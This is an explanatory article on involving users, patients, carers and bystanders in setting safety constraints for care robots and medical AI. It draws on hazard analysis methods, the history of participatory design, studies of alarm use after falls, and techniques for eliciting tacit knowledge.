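# Involving users, patients and bystanders in setting safety constraints for robots and medical AI

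## What it means to set safety constraints with the people affected

Robots that work among people and AI systems that support medical care have limits on what they may do. For example, a delivery robot must stop when someone steps into its path, and a hospital program must raise an alarm when a patient's risk score passes a set level and stay silent below it. Such a limit is a safety constraint if it is specific enough for anyone to recognise a breach. The stakeholders include everyone who uses or operates the system, receives treatment from it, works beside it or encounters it. Some are bystanders who did not choose to use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of the delivery robot or a visitor who walks past a care robot's camera. Many of the methods for involving stakeholders in setting these constraints draw on participatory design, a tradition that began in Scandinavian factories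 in the 1970s.

### A person on the floor

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use a prototype home robot with an arm as the running example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. The robot supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Prospective users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define its two jobs, which are to help cook a simple pasta dish and to call emergency support if there is a fire or the user is lying on the floor. Suppose the robot finds the user on the floor and asks whether to call someone, and the user says no.

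Four terms help to analyse this situation. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define it more exactly as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. Here the hazard is that a person who cannot get up lies on the floor with no help on the way. A failure mode is a particular way the system, or someone's use of it, goes wrong. The speech recogniser may misrecognise the answer, or the user may say no because a blow to the head has left them confused. In one faulty design that Calinescu and colleagues examine, the robot keeps fetching ingredients before it attends to the fall. A requirement is any statement of what the system must do or be, such as "the robot brings the pasta to the cook". A safety constraint is a requirement that prevents a hazard or limits the damage if one arises. Here, the robot must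 summon help for a person on the floor unless that person is able to answer and has refused. An earlier draft of this constraint lacked the words "able to answer" and treated missing assent as a refusal, which would have barred the robot from calling help for someone unconscious.

### Why the technology does not settle the limits

Once an analyst has identified a hazard, deriving the constraint is easy. Leveson and Thomas invert the hazard, so if the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance. The harder step comes earlier, when analysts decide what counts as a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's procedure, analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss to avoid. Anything unacceptable to any stakeholder may count, so an ambulance crew in the living room could be a loss for the person who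 said no. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines harm more narrowly. As the Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes it, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition covers a broken hip but does not obviously cover the loss of one's independence, and engineers cannot decide which definition to use by measuring the robot.

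Even where everyone agrees on the harm, a machine that works as specified can cause it in an unforeseen setting. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The cars moved with their engines off on the local ferries, so they all disabled themselves and blocked the boats until tow trucks came, although no component had failed. Care robots raise smaller versions of the same problem, because the same arm motion can be acceptable in one situation and not in another. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, except when the user is undressed, and even then it opens them if the user is highly distressed.

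How people behave around a machine is also hard to predict from its design. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls. In 143 of these the person was alone and could not get up. The person had a call alarm in 141 of those 143 falls, but did not use it in 113 of the 141 (80%). In 38 of the falls the person was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those 38 the alarm was not used. Long periods on the floor can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and death.

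The participants' reasons varied. One woman was wearing her alarm but didn't use it because she feared ending up in hospital. Another person wanted to get up unaided and was annoyed at needing help. Others had left the pendant on a bedside table, or assumed that it would not work in the street. Severe cognitive impairment multiplied the odds of a long time on the floor by about eight, though the sample was so small that this figure is very uncertain. The 80% therefore includes both people who chose not to call for help and people who could not, and Fleming and Brayne do not give the proportions. These were push-button alarms, so a person could decline help by doing nothing. A robot that detects falls by itself removes that option, so somebody has to decide whether to add a rule that restores it.

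Older people also disagree about what that rule should be. *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence* (Fothergill, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of alarms and sensors in the home. Some people did not want anyone to know about their falls, because they feared pressure to enter hospital or a care home. Those who felt at high risk of losing their independence were more willing to give up control in return for safety. A few pressed the alarm because they wanted company.

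Staff and residents also adapt devices in ways that no manual describes. *Good care and adverse effects* describes a Swedish care home where some residents called the staff by banging a drinking glass, even though they had alarms. One resident, almost a hundred years old, had a plastic lever above her alarm because her weak fingers made the button hard to push. *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* reports that nurses thought new graduates were quick to put an alarm on every confused patient, while experienced colleagues were more willing to give a patient a chance without one. Nurses also relied on alarms more at night, when few staff were on duty. These studies are too small to show how common such habits are, but they show that a limit chosen for one shift or user may be wrong for another.

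### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people affected share in the decisions as well as giving opinions. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, dates its beginning to 1970, when computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers studied the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, credits Kristen Nygaard and the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union with pioneering it. According to Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024), in *Participatory design*, the union's project led to proposals for computer-based planning systems on the shop floor and to changes in how the work was organised. It also produced a textbook that taught union members about planning, control and data processing. Without that knowledge, they could hardly have bargained over such systems.

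The motive was political. Ehn describes a strong commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that workers should share in running the workplace. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, add that unions feared computers would replace workers or make their jobs less skilled. By the late 1970s, automation was reaching beyond routine tasks into crafts and nursing.

The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1986, according to the historian Lundin. Nordic graphic workers' unions started it, and *Co-operative Design* states that its aim was to create powerful tools that would enhance their users' skills. The project dealt with page make-up and image processing for newspapers. Ehn recounts that the researchers began with the usual interviews and system diagrams. According to Bauhaus Dessau, the design institution, the breakthrough came later, when the project introduced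 prototypes and mock-ups, including a cardboard laser printer. Workers could use these to act out a job that did not yet exist and notice what was wrong with it.

The use of cardboard was based on the principle of mutual learning. Designers have to learn how people work now, while those people learn what the technology could do. Otherwise, designers automate a job they have misunderstood, and workers can only ask for what they already know. Elmqvist and colleagues pair this principle with democracy. The learning is meant to equip people to take part in decisions, including where power is unequal.

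This view of skill brought participatory design into conflict with the artificial intelligence of the early 1980s. The field's leading commercial hope was the expert system, a program that stored a specialist's knowledge as written rules. Its builders assumed that experts could state what they knew if they were questioned patiently enough. Critics whose work developed alongside participatory design argued that much expertise is tacit, meaning that people show it in what they do and notice but cannot readily put it into words. For example, a typesetter may see that a page is out of balance without being able to give a rule for it.

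The quarrel matters for safety constraints because a constraint is a written rule. If the critics were right, a group of nurses cannot put into words everything they know about when to give a patient a chance. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. But a constraint can do less than an expert system was meant to do. It can mark the point at which the machine must stop and fetch the nurse, without reproducing the nurse's judgement. People may be able to agree on that point even where they cannot explain the skill the nurse then uses.

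### What participants can change

Usability tests, surveys and consultations involve users too. Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation and Democracy* distinguishes participation, which is involvement in developing a system, from influence, which is the power to make design decisions. The practical test of influence is to ask what participants can change.

In the example of the robot and the fallen person, volunteers in a usability test might lie on a mat and try to answer the robot, and the team would learn that its voice is too quiet. From a survey, the team would learn what share of older people want the robot to call for help. In a consultation, users would comment on a draft rule, and the team alone would decide how to respond. In participatory design, users would help decide how long the robot waits, whether it tries a neighbour before an ambulance, and whether it should watch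 for falls at all.

A project's label is a poor guide to which of these took place. Wacnik and colleagues reviewed 88 design articles and found that "participatory design" had become an umbrella term for projects that engage stakeholders in some way. In 65 of the articles people took part at several stages, but taking part does not guarantee any say in decisions. Elmqvist and colleagues cite an analysis of participatory AI research in which most projects informed or consulted people and few gave them control. Dyck, Galetzka and colleagues (2026), in *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot*, hold full involvement to a demanding standard that includes the power to end the project. In their own work on a therapy robot for children, they describe the clinical staff as fully involved, while the young patients took part in testing prototypes.

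### Two reasons for sharing the decision

People who favour participation argue mainly that those who must live with a system have a right to a say in it, and that they know things the developers do not. The Scandinavian literature also contains the argument that people resist a change less when they have helped to shape it. That argument concerns acceptance, however, and people can accept an unsafe machine. Dyck and colleagues list five benefits of involving users. Four are practical: more accurate requirements, better-chosen features, readier acceptance and better understanding of the system. Only the fifth, a larger role in the organisation's decisions, has much to do with rights.

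People affected by a system may be involved because they have a right to take part or because their knowledge could make it safer, and these two reasons call for different evidence. Judging whether a project honoured the right means finding out who took part, which decisions were open to them, and what happened when they objected. Accident figures are irrelevant to that judgement. The claim about knowledge needs evidence that participants found hazards the developers had missed, that the design changed as a result, and that fewer people were harmed than if experts had spent the same hours on the problem.

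Giving residents a say does not guarantee safer constraints. They might vote that the robot should always respect a refusal, and more of them might then spend the night on the floor. It is also possible to learn from residents without sharing decisions with them. The researcher in the Swedish care home learned about the drinking glasses by watching and asking, which did not require giving residents any power over the alarm system. If knowledge were the only goal, good observation might sometimes be enough. The case for sharing decisions rests more heavily on the right to a say, or on the further claim that people disclose more and think harder when their answers affect the outcome.

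The right is also harder to put into practice outside the workplace. Metal workers had a union that could appoint representatives and bargain for them, but pedestrians on a delivery robot's route have no such body. Researchers have begun to approach such people directly. *Participatory Design with Stakeholders* (2025), for example, describes workshops on what the general public expects of social robots in public spaces.

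### Hazard analysis

Engineers derive constraints through hazard analysis. They list what can go wrong, estimate how severe and how frequent the harm would be, and set limits to prevent or contain it. Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019), manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. In the standard, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

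Three methods of analysis are common:

- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part, or a task step by step, and asks how each could fail and what would follow.
- HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each intended function in order to uncover possible deviations.
- STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, examines the commands that people and software give within a system and asks when each would be unsafe, even if nothing has broken.

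These hazard analysis methods all depend on what the analysts believe about the people involved. An FMEA team that expected anyone with an alarm to press it would have rated "alarm not pressed" as a rare failure, but in Cambridge it happened in four out of five falls. STPA needs the same kind of knowledge. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller withholds it when safety requires it, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too short or too long a time. An engineer can work out without help that withholding the command "call emergency support" is unsafe when a person is unconscious, but to learn when giving it does harm, someone has to ask the people who would rather stay on the floor than have the call made.

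## Deciding who takes part and what they may change

A team that wants to hear from people who would rather stay on the floor after a fall has to look for them. Many teams start with people who are easy to reach, such as the developers' friends, who can probably get up on their own. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers. In 74 of the projects, the leaders picked the participants themselves, and one interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects recruited through a relationship they had built with a community.

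### Listing the stakeholders

It is safer to list everyone the system affects before approaching anyone. One way is to go through each role around the system, as in this example for the home robot that calls for help after a fall.

| Role | Who this could be | What they could help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct user | The person who lives with the robot | Whether it may call for help against their wishes |
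| Operator | Staff who answer its emergency calls | What it must report in a call |
| Carer | A daughter who visits at weekends | Whether it tries a relative before an ambulance |
| Patient | Someone just home from hip surgery | How long it may wait for an answer |
| Maintainer | The technician who replaces its sensors | What it does while a sensor is out of order |
| Bystander | A neighbour or visiting grandchild | Whether its camera runs when guests are present |

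One person can fill several roles, and some roles are easy to forget. A cleaner, for example, may be the only person within earshot when an alarm sounds. *Co-design with affect stories and applied ethics for health technologies* adds receptionists and cleaners to the list where they are relevant.

The team then goes through the list twice more, first asking who would be hurt worst if the system failed, then who is least like the developers. Otherwise, the team tends to fill each role with the most typical person. A retired teacher with a bad hip can describe what falling is like, but a robot that waits for a spoken answer would be more dangerous to someone who lost their speech in a stroke. Developers who have always been able to speak may not think of that danger.

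A system may also make judgements about people who do not operate it. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, asked 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers about a program that predicts the risk of depression after childbirth. Patients feared that a high score could lead child protection services to take their child, and at least one developer knew of this fear. Another developer thought that patients' opinions were missing from the research, but doubted that developers were the right people to collect them.

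Projects often leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 AI projects and found that most recruited the system's end users or the people who label its data. Some project teams explained whom they had excluded. One project on a tool for healthcare workers included no patients because they were harder to engage and had a less direct relationship to the system. That reasoning is risky when patients bear the consequences of the system's errors.

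Yalçın (2025), in *Stakeholder Selection Framework for Participatory Design of Social Robots*, observes that the design team usually chooses stakeholders case by case, and proposes a formal scoring procedure instead. The procedure uses one matrix to rate how strongly each of ten dimensions of a robot, such as its autonomy or how close it comes to people, depends on different kinds of expertise. It uses a second matrix to check whether the chosen stakeholders are compatible with one another. The kinds of expertise come from fields such as healthcare, education and government, so the procedure looks better suited to assembling a panel of specialists than to finding the person who would be hurt worst.

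### When someone else has to answer

Newborn babies, unconscious patients and people with advanced dementia cannot answer for themselves, so a proxy participant, such as a relative or a nurse, has to speak for them. A spouse may remember what an unconscious adult thought before the illness, but a newborn has never had opinions, so the parents can only judge what would be best for the child. A person with dementia may hold firm views today that conflict with those they held ten years ago. Some people with dementia can still take part directly, as the home robot's prospective users in Barcelona did.

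Proxies are often wrong about what the other person wants. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients chose treatments for hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the choices. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them. People's preferences about a robot's rules may be easier or harder to predict than their preferences about treatment, but there is no obvious reason to expect proxies to predict them perfectly.

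Carers also have their own interests. If the robot calls an ambulance after every fall, the carer can sleep without worrying, but the user has to spend the night in hospital. A team can ask the carer separately what the user would want and what the carer wants, and record both answers as coming from the carer.

In the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, educators played the part of children, and actors played patients talking to a health counselling program. One company asked its own employees to speak for customers from similar backgrounds, although it could have asked the customers. Other teams trained a statistical model on stakeholders' choices and used it to vote on their behalf. This saves people from voting many times a day, but it records their opinions at only one moment. A researcher who had built such a model said that many participants' priorities had changed by the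 end of the exercise.

### How often the intended users are missing

Robotics researchers often use volunteers without disabilities as proxies for disabled people. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, reviewed 87 papers with user studies of robots that feed, guide, dress or fetch things for people with disabilities. Half of the papers included no disabled participants. Only 14 papers reported an early study that shaped a design, though nearly all of those studies included disabled participants. Most evaluations near the end of development included only people without disabilities.

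Some researchers simulated a disability with blindfolds, braces or deliberate falls. This can exaggerate some problems and hide others. A sighted volunteer in a blindfold may stumble over an obstacle that an experienced cane user would find, and may never discover that the robot gets in the way of the cane. A volunteer whose arm is in a brace can still feel the robot pressing too hard, which some patients cannot.

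*User Involvement in Robotic Wheelchair Development* (Chavarria, Price Torrendell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work published between 2015 and 2025 on wheelchairs that steer or brake partly by themselves. It found verifiable involvement of end users in 23 of 399 records, or about 6%. This percentage overstates the neglect, because the screening also removed reviews and papers on other kinds of wheelchair. The 50 papers that passed the first screening are a better guide, since all of them seemed to involve users. On a full reading, 27 of them contained no clear evidence that disabled people had taken part. Some had relied on dummies, simulated data or non-disabled volunteers, and others counted customisable settings as user involvement. The other 23 papers make up 46% of the 50, close to the half in the 2023 review, although the two reviews covered different robots and used different selection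 rules.

Users had little influence even in the 23 papers that passed. In 15, users only evaluated an existing design, and in eight they helped define what the wheelchair should do. About a third mixed disabled and non-disabled participants. One of these had 17 non-disabled people and two wheelchair users, so its averages mostly reflect people who do not need the device. Many studies relied on users with 16 or more years of experience, who may handle a sudden swerve better than someone in their first month. About 89% of the research team members were engineers. In one project, a scientist with quadriplegia defined the features and worked with students on the design, which Chavarria and colleagues treat as a rare case of real co-design.

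Autistic people have also had little say in research on robots meant for them. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that most of the studies it examined excluded autistic people from the design stage, and nearly a fifth excluded their perspectives at every stage.

### How many people are enough

Suppose a share p of possible participants would meet a certain fault during a test. One person picked at random misses it with probability 1 − p. If n people take part independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one of them meets it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

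A hospital robot's sensor might overlook the footrests of some wheelchairs, a fault that half of all wheelchair users would meet and nobody else would. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the people who answer a general advertisement, each recruit has a 1% chance (0.02 × 0.5) of meeting the fault. Fifteen general recruits would then have only a 14% chance of finding it, and the team would need 299 to reach 95%. Five wheelchair users would have a 97% chance, because each has a 50% chance of meeting the fault.

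The calculation assumes that participants are independent. If all five wheelchair users come from the same clinic and use the same model of chair, they may all meet the fault or all miss it. In that extreme case, the probability falls to 50%, the same as for a single user. The calculation also assumes that whoever meets the fault notices and reports it, but people may blame themselves or keep quiet out of politeness. If only half of those who meet the fault report it, five wheelchair users have a 76% chance of revealing it, and the team needs 11 wheelchair users or 598 general recruits to reach 95%.

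The well-known rule that five users are enough for a usability test is based on the same formula. In the early 1990s Robert Virzi argued that four or five participants would reveal 80% of usability problems. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised the number five in 2000, using an average p of 31%, which means that five users find about 84% of the problems. Critics soon found much more variation than this suggested. Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported in 2001 that the first five users in their website tests had found only 35% of the problems. In 2003 Laura Faulkner drew random groups of five from 60 test users. The groups found about 85% of the problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%.

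Nielsen's advice was more careful than the slogan. He recommended several small tests with fixes between them, and more participants if a product had very different groups of users. But researchers have used the rule to defend small samples in other settings. Chavarria and colleagues describe a team that cited Virzi when it tested a robotic wheelchair with ten people. The team later conceded, in another ten-user study, that the small sample might have hidden real differences in how users perceived the chair.

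For safety, the average share of problems found is the wrong target, because one rare fault may be worse than all the common ones together. If one wheelchair user in 20 would meet a fault, a test with five users will miss it 77% of the time, and the team needs 59 users for a 95% chance of finding it. If ten users finish a test without trouble, a fault that would affect up to a quarter of such users could still be there, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even testing with the minimum number of users set by medical device regulators cannot rule out a rare fault. However, the formula covers only what happens during the test, and the team can also ask someone who has used a wheelchair for 16 years about rare accidents they remember.

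### What participants may decide

Recruiting the right people achieves little if the organisation has already made every important decision. *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), sensibly has organisations decide when to engage people before they decide whom to engage. A wheelchair user who joins after the sensors are in place can comment on the warning sound, but it is probably too late to move the sensors.

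Delgado and colleagues distinguish four modes of participation, from consulting, through including and collaborating, to owning. For example, a hospital might be choosing when an alarm should sound. If it consults nurses and patients, they rank settings engineers have drawn up. If it includes them, they discuss the merits of those settings with the experts. If it collaborates with them, they help devise new options. If they own the process, they decide how to run it and what it produces, and they could conclude that the ward does not need the alarm.

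This spectrum builds on the ladder of citizen participation that the planner Sherry Arnstein described in 1969, which has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, recounts that Arnstein called the middle rungs tokenism because people on them are heard but gain no authority. Delgado and colleagues reject the common defence that any participation is better than none, because a token exercise can crowd out a more meaningful one. They do not insist, however, that every project should aim for ownership.

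Most of the 80 projects they analysed were at the consulting end. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight allowed input on the model itself, such as which data it used or its decision threshold. This low number is the most worrying result for safety constraints, because the decision threshold determines when an alarm sounds. None let participants reject AI altogether, partly because the researchers had selected AI projects.

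*Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites the same analysis for the claim that 85% of participatory AI projects engage stakeholders only once. In the original, by Delgado and colleagues, 85% (68 of 80) is the share of projects that asked people about their preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-playing. Of those 68 projects, 57 engaged people only once. This is 84% of the 68, which may explain the error, but 71% of all 80. Delgado and colleagues also count 18 projects that met the same participants more than once, so up to 62 (78%) did not. Most projects in this sample of published research therefore engaged people only once.

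In interviews, researchers blamed short timelines, limited funds and pressure to publish for keeping participation brief. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Longer engagement is possible with more resources. The European Society of Cardiology describes a heart-failure project that involved more than 200 stakeholders in its first two years. The project then held a third round of sessions at five clinical sites, where patients and clinicians commented on the first version of a risk prediction tool.

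### A heart-failure tool that patients redesigned

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues wanted to know what patients would contribute if they could decide what a tool was for. Their pilot study, published in August 2026, involved 11 people with heart failure. The tool predicts cardiovascular risk and is meant to help doctors decide whether someone in the emergency department can safely go home. The patients took an e-learning course and attended a webinar on AI, then met in person for a two-day workshop. Its five facilitated sessions were structured around FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy medical AI. At the end, the patients designed their own ideal tool. The researchers analysed recordings, surveys and the materials the patients had made.

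The patients were used to commenting on things that others had already designed, and took time to start acting as designers. They worked in two separate groups, which arrived at similar designs. Both groups turned the clinicians' tool into one for patients. They wanted it to consider the whole person as well as the acute clinical measurements, and to describe the risk in words, with clear next steps, instead of giving a number. Each patient would choose how much explanation to see. Because the tool would predict their own risk of death, the groups also built in emotional safeguards.

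The patients also specified that the tool should withhold any prediction it could not make reliably. This is called abstention, and it is the closest of their requests to a safety constraint. To make it one, someone still has to define "reliably" and decide what the patient sees instead. A patient might take the lack of a prediction as good news and go home. The tool could avoid this by displaying a message that it has no answer and that the patient should see a doctor.

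Making patients the main audience also creates new hazards. A patient may read a prediction alone, without the examination a doctor would consider alongside it. In the interviews about depression after childbirth, patients wanted a health professional to interpret the program's output, but the professionals did not always feel they had the time or training. Those patients also struggled to understand what the percentages meant and why the program recommended a referral above 30%. Their difficulty supports the heart patients' preference for words and next steps. Ordinary interviews were enough to reveal the problem, without a course and a two-day workshop.

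Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that patients produce specifications which "a purely technical process would miss". The pilot cannot show this, because no team of engineers or clinicians did the same task for comparison. Engineers might well have proposed abstention, since they already know it as a machine learning technique. The agreement between the two groups is encouraging, but both had taken the same course and followed the same programme, which could have steered them towards similar answers. The study also does not show that the patients' tool would be safer, since their designs had not yet been used in the real one. A stronger study would give the same brief to patients, clinicians and engineers, and ask judges who did not know which group wrote each answer to compare the hazards identified.

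### Training, pay and the burden of taking part

The heart patients' course responded to a common difficulty. A researcher told Delgado and colleagues that people cannot discuss design choices until someone explains what those choices would do. But training can also teach participants to think like the developers, who then lose an outside view. Asking participants about their experiences and worries both before and after the course may help.

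Developers have as much to learn as participants do. In several projects, only user research specialists talked to participants, and they passed on what they heard. An AI researcher on one such project "hardly got to talk to them at all". Developers in that position cannot ask participants what they meant, and details that seemed unimportant to the specialists may never reach the software.

Taking part can also be hard work. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, list what a person with a motor impairment may have to do before visiting a laboratory: book a carer, arrange a suitable vehicle, and move meals and medicines to other times. Payment for the session does not make up for this effort. The researchers therefore tried other arrangements. Ten people remotely controlled a robot in a kitchen, which spared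 them the journey, though a remote test cannot show what happens when a robot touches its user. Another team rented a booth at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care, and tested a robot arm with 24 people in four days. The team had to cope with noise, poor wireless connections and participants who could not come back another day.

A third option is to work with a few people for years. In a project on a robot that feeds its user, two people with motor impairments served as community researchers, meaning members of the affected group who join the research team long term. Across their projects, Nanavati and colleagues learned from such partners that a person's voice can be stronger on some days than others, which affects how accurately a machine recognises their speech. A single visit might not reveal this variation, which matters for any robot that must stop on a spoken command. However,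 the long-term partners were all technology enthusiasts, so the teams also ran short studies with more people. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton observe that early participatory methods for AI often favoured the number of participants over the depth and length of their involvement.

Participants can help set the terms of their own involvement. In *Ethical Participatory Design of Social Robots Through Co-Construction of Participatory Design Protocols*, Datey, Soper and colleagues asked 19 people, including victims, researchers and a nurse, to plan a project on robots that would help prevent sexual violence. The group wanted participants to be paid $20 to $40 an hour and to have access to therapy for as long as the robot's development lasted, because one free session might do more harm than good. Group sessions would have at most four or five people and last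 no longer than two hours. Anyone could press a button to skip a question without having to explain their discomfort aloud. Heterosexual men would take part in separate sessions. Few robot projects need all of this, but the button could also help people who are asked to recall a night spent on the floor after a fall, or to discuss their own risk of death.

These arrangements cost money. Kim and colleagues found that some projects recruited more widely by letting people take part online and at flexible times, which is fairly cheap. But people who lack a reliable connection or speak another language need more help. The essay on the OECD's website reports that in Malawi the cost of travel, translation and compensation for community meetings exceeded typical budgets for developing AI. Teams that don't budget for these costs will tend to hear from people who can afford to take part unpaid.

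## Drawing out what users know but do not say

When a team asks participants for their requirements, the answers are usually incomplete, even from people who know their work well and want to help. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, describe an art expert who wanted software for attributing paintings to artists. The expert didn't mention that many of the important pictures existed only on paper until the analyst asked which file format the picture archives used. The expert had known this but hadn't thought it relevant.

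A doctor in the same study wanted software to reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, but the doctor's examples included general practitioners who had prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. When the analyst pointed out the mismatch, the doctor hesitated for ten seconds and then said the main goal was to help general practitioners recognise conditions that could be severe. This change of goal affects the safety constraints, because software meant to reduce referrals would tend to keep doubtful cases away from the specialist, while software meant to catch severe disease would refer them.

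### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In an example that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, he notes that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. People leave things untold for several reasons, and each calls for a different way of asking:

- Some knowledge is merely unspoken. A night nurse may know that the wireless signal fails at the end of the corridor, and would say so if anyone asked.
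- Some is too familiar to notice. A carer may always approach one resident from the left because he is deaf in his right ear, and may no longer think of this as a decision.
- Some is bodily skill. A physiotherapist can feel that a patient is about to lose balance, but may not be able to describe the feeling.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides the subject slightly differently, into three kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, for example because people are keeping a secret or don't realise what someone else needs to know. This covers the nurse's case and probably the carer's. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill. Collective knowledge is what people have only as members of a society, such as a sense of how long to wait before repeating a question. Collins stresses that these kinds usually occur together, so a team will seldom get everything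 it needs from one method.

Sometimes nobody knows what makes a practice work. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Some got the length of one electrical lead right by copying a working laser, without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this counts as knowledge, since nobody seems to have been aware of it. A safety analyst should look for such cases whether or not they count as knowledge. A ward may keep its patients safe partly through a habit or a piece of furniture that no one would think to mention, and a robot could interfere with it.

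### Misunderstandings as clues

Ferrari and colleagues adapt a formal definition of tacit knowledge from Gervasi and colleagues. Relevant knowledge is tacit in an interview if the customer has it but cannot express it properly, the customer says something else connected with it, and the analyst does not grasp it. If the connected remark is puzzling or contradicts something the customer said earlier, a follow-up question may bring out the tacit knowledge.

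Ferrari and colleagues simulated 34 interviews in which 18 people, 11 of them experts in fields such as healthcare and agronomy, described software they would like. The analyst found 232 of their remarks ambiguous. In the interviews with the field experts, 61% of the ambiguous remarks led to unspoken knowledge about the field, and only 4% led to nothing new. However, the researchers judged their own interviews and say the work was not a rigorous empirical study.

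The method also fails when the analyst misunderstands a remark in a way that seems to make sense, because the analyst then has no reason to ask about it. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, found that reviewing interviews afterwards revealed a considerable number of ambiguities that had gone unnoticed. Recording the interview and having a second person listen to it is therefore a precaution that takes little effort. But listening again cannot reveal what neither side knows. In one of the simulated interviews, a customer and the analyst discussed the safety of a smart lift at length, and neither knew to ask about its certification.

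### Watching people where they work

In a contextual interview, the researcher watches people where they use the system and asks about what they have just done. On a ward, this could mean following a nurse through several shifts, including a night shift, and noting each action that differs from the written procedure. The researcher asks about each one as soon as the nurse is free, using concrete questions such as "what were you looking at when you turned back?" Afterwards, the researcher compares the notes with the procedure and asks other nurses whether they do the same.

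This method can uncover habits that people deny. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses' workarounds, describes a nurse who denied ever using them in a private interview, although the researchers had seen the nurse do so. In a group discussion, the same nurse agreed that workarounds were a normal part of the day. Some nurses gave medicines early but waited until the scheduled time to sign for them in the electronic system. To prevent mistakes, they often told colleagues informally that the patient had already had the medicine. These warnings would not reach a robot that relied on the electronic record, so it might bring a second dose.

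Researchers can also compare procedure and practice step by step. *Enhancing team process improvement* describes a study of how eight hospital wards checked patients' medication lists at discharge. The researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which diagrams each activity with its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. They made one general diagram from national guidelines, then two for each ward, one showing the work as the protocol described it and the other as staff did it. They discussed the differences with the ward teams, who proposed improvements. The researchers drew on interviews with staff, so the diagrams could omit a habit that a nurse would deny.

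Observing that someone has departed from a protocol is not enough to know why. *Nurses' challenges and strategies for safeguarding care quality and safety*, a Dutch study, identifies three triggers: standard risk assessments that do not suit nursing practice, protocols that do not match daily work, and disagreements between nurses and other professionals about what good and safe care is. Better information might solve the first two problems, but a disagreement about values needs negotiation.

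Watching people can also correct their accounts of their own needs. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Petrich and colleagues that compared videos of people's everyday lives with their survey answers. In the videos, the most important tasks were picking things up and putting them down, opening and closing doors, and using switches and buttons. In the survey, people gave different priorities.

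Observation has two main weaknesses. Staff may follow the rules more closely when someone is watching, and an observer who stays for a week will probably not see an accident that happens once a year.

### Going back over a near miss

A critical-incident interview is better suited to rare events. The interviewer asks the person to describe one real near miss and listens without interrupting. They then draw a timeline together, and for each decision the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they expected to happen, and what a beginner might have missed. Next, the interviewer changes one detail at a time. For example, they might ask someone who fell and chose not to press their alarm whether they would have pressed it after another hour, or if the call had gone to a neighbour. The answers suggest where a constraint should change the robot's behaviour.

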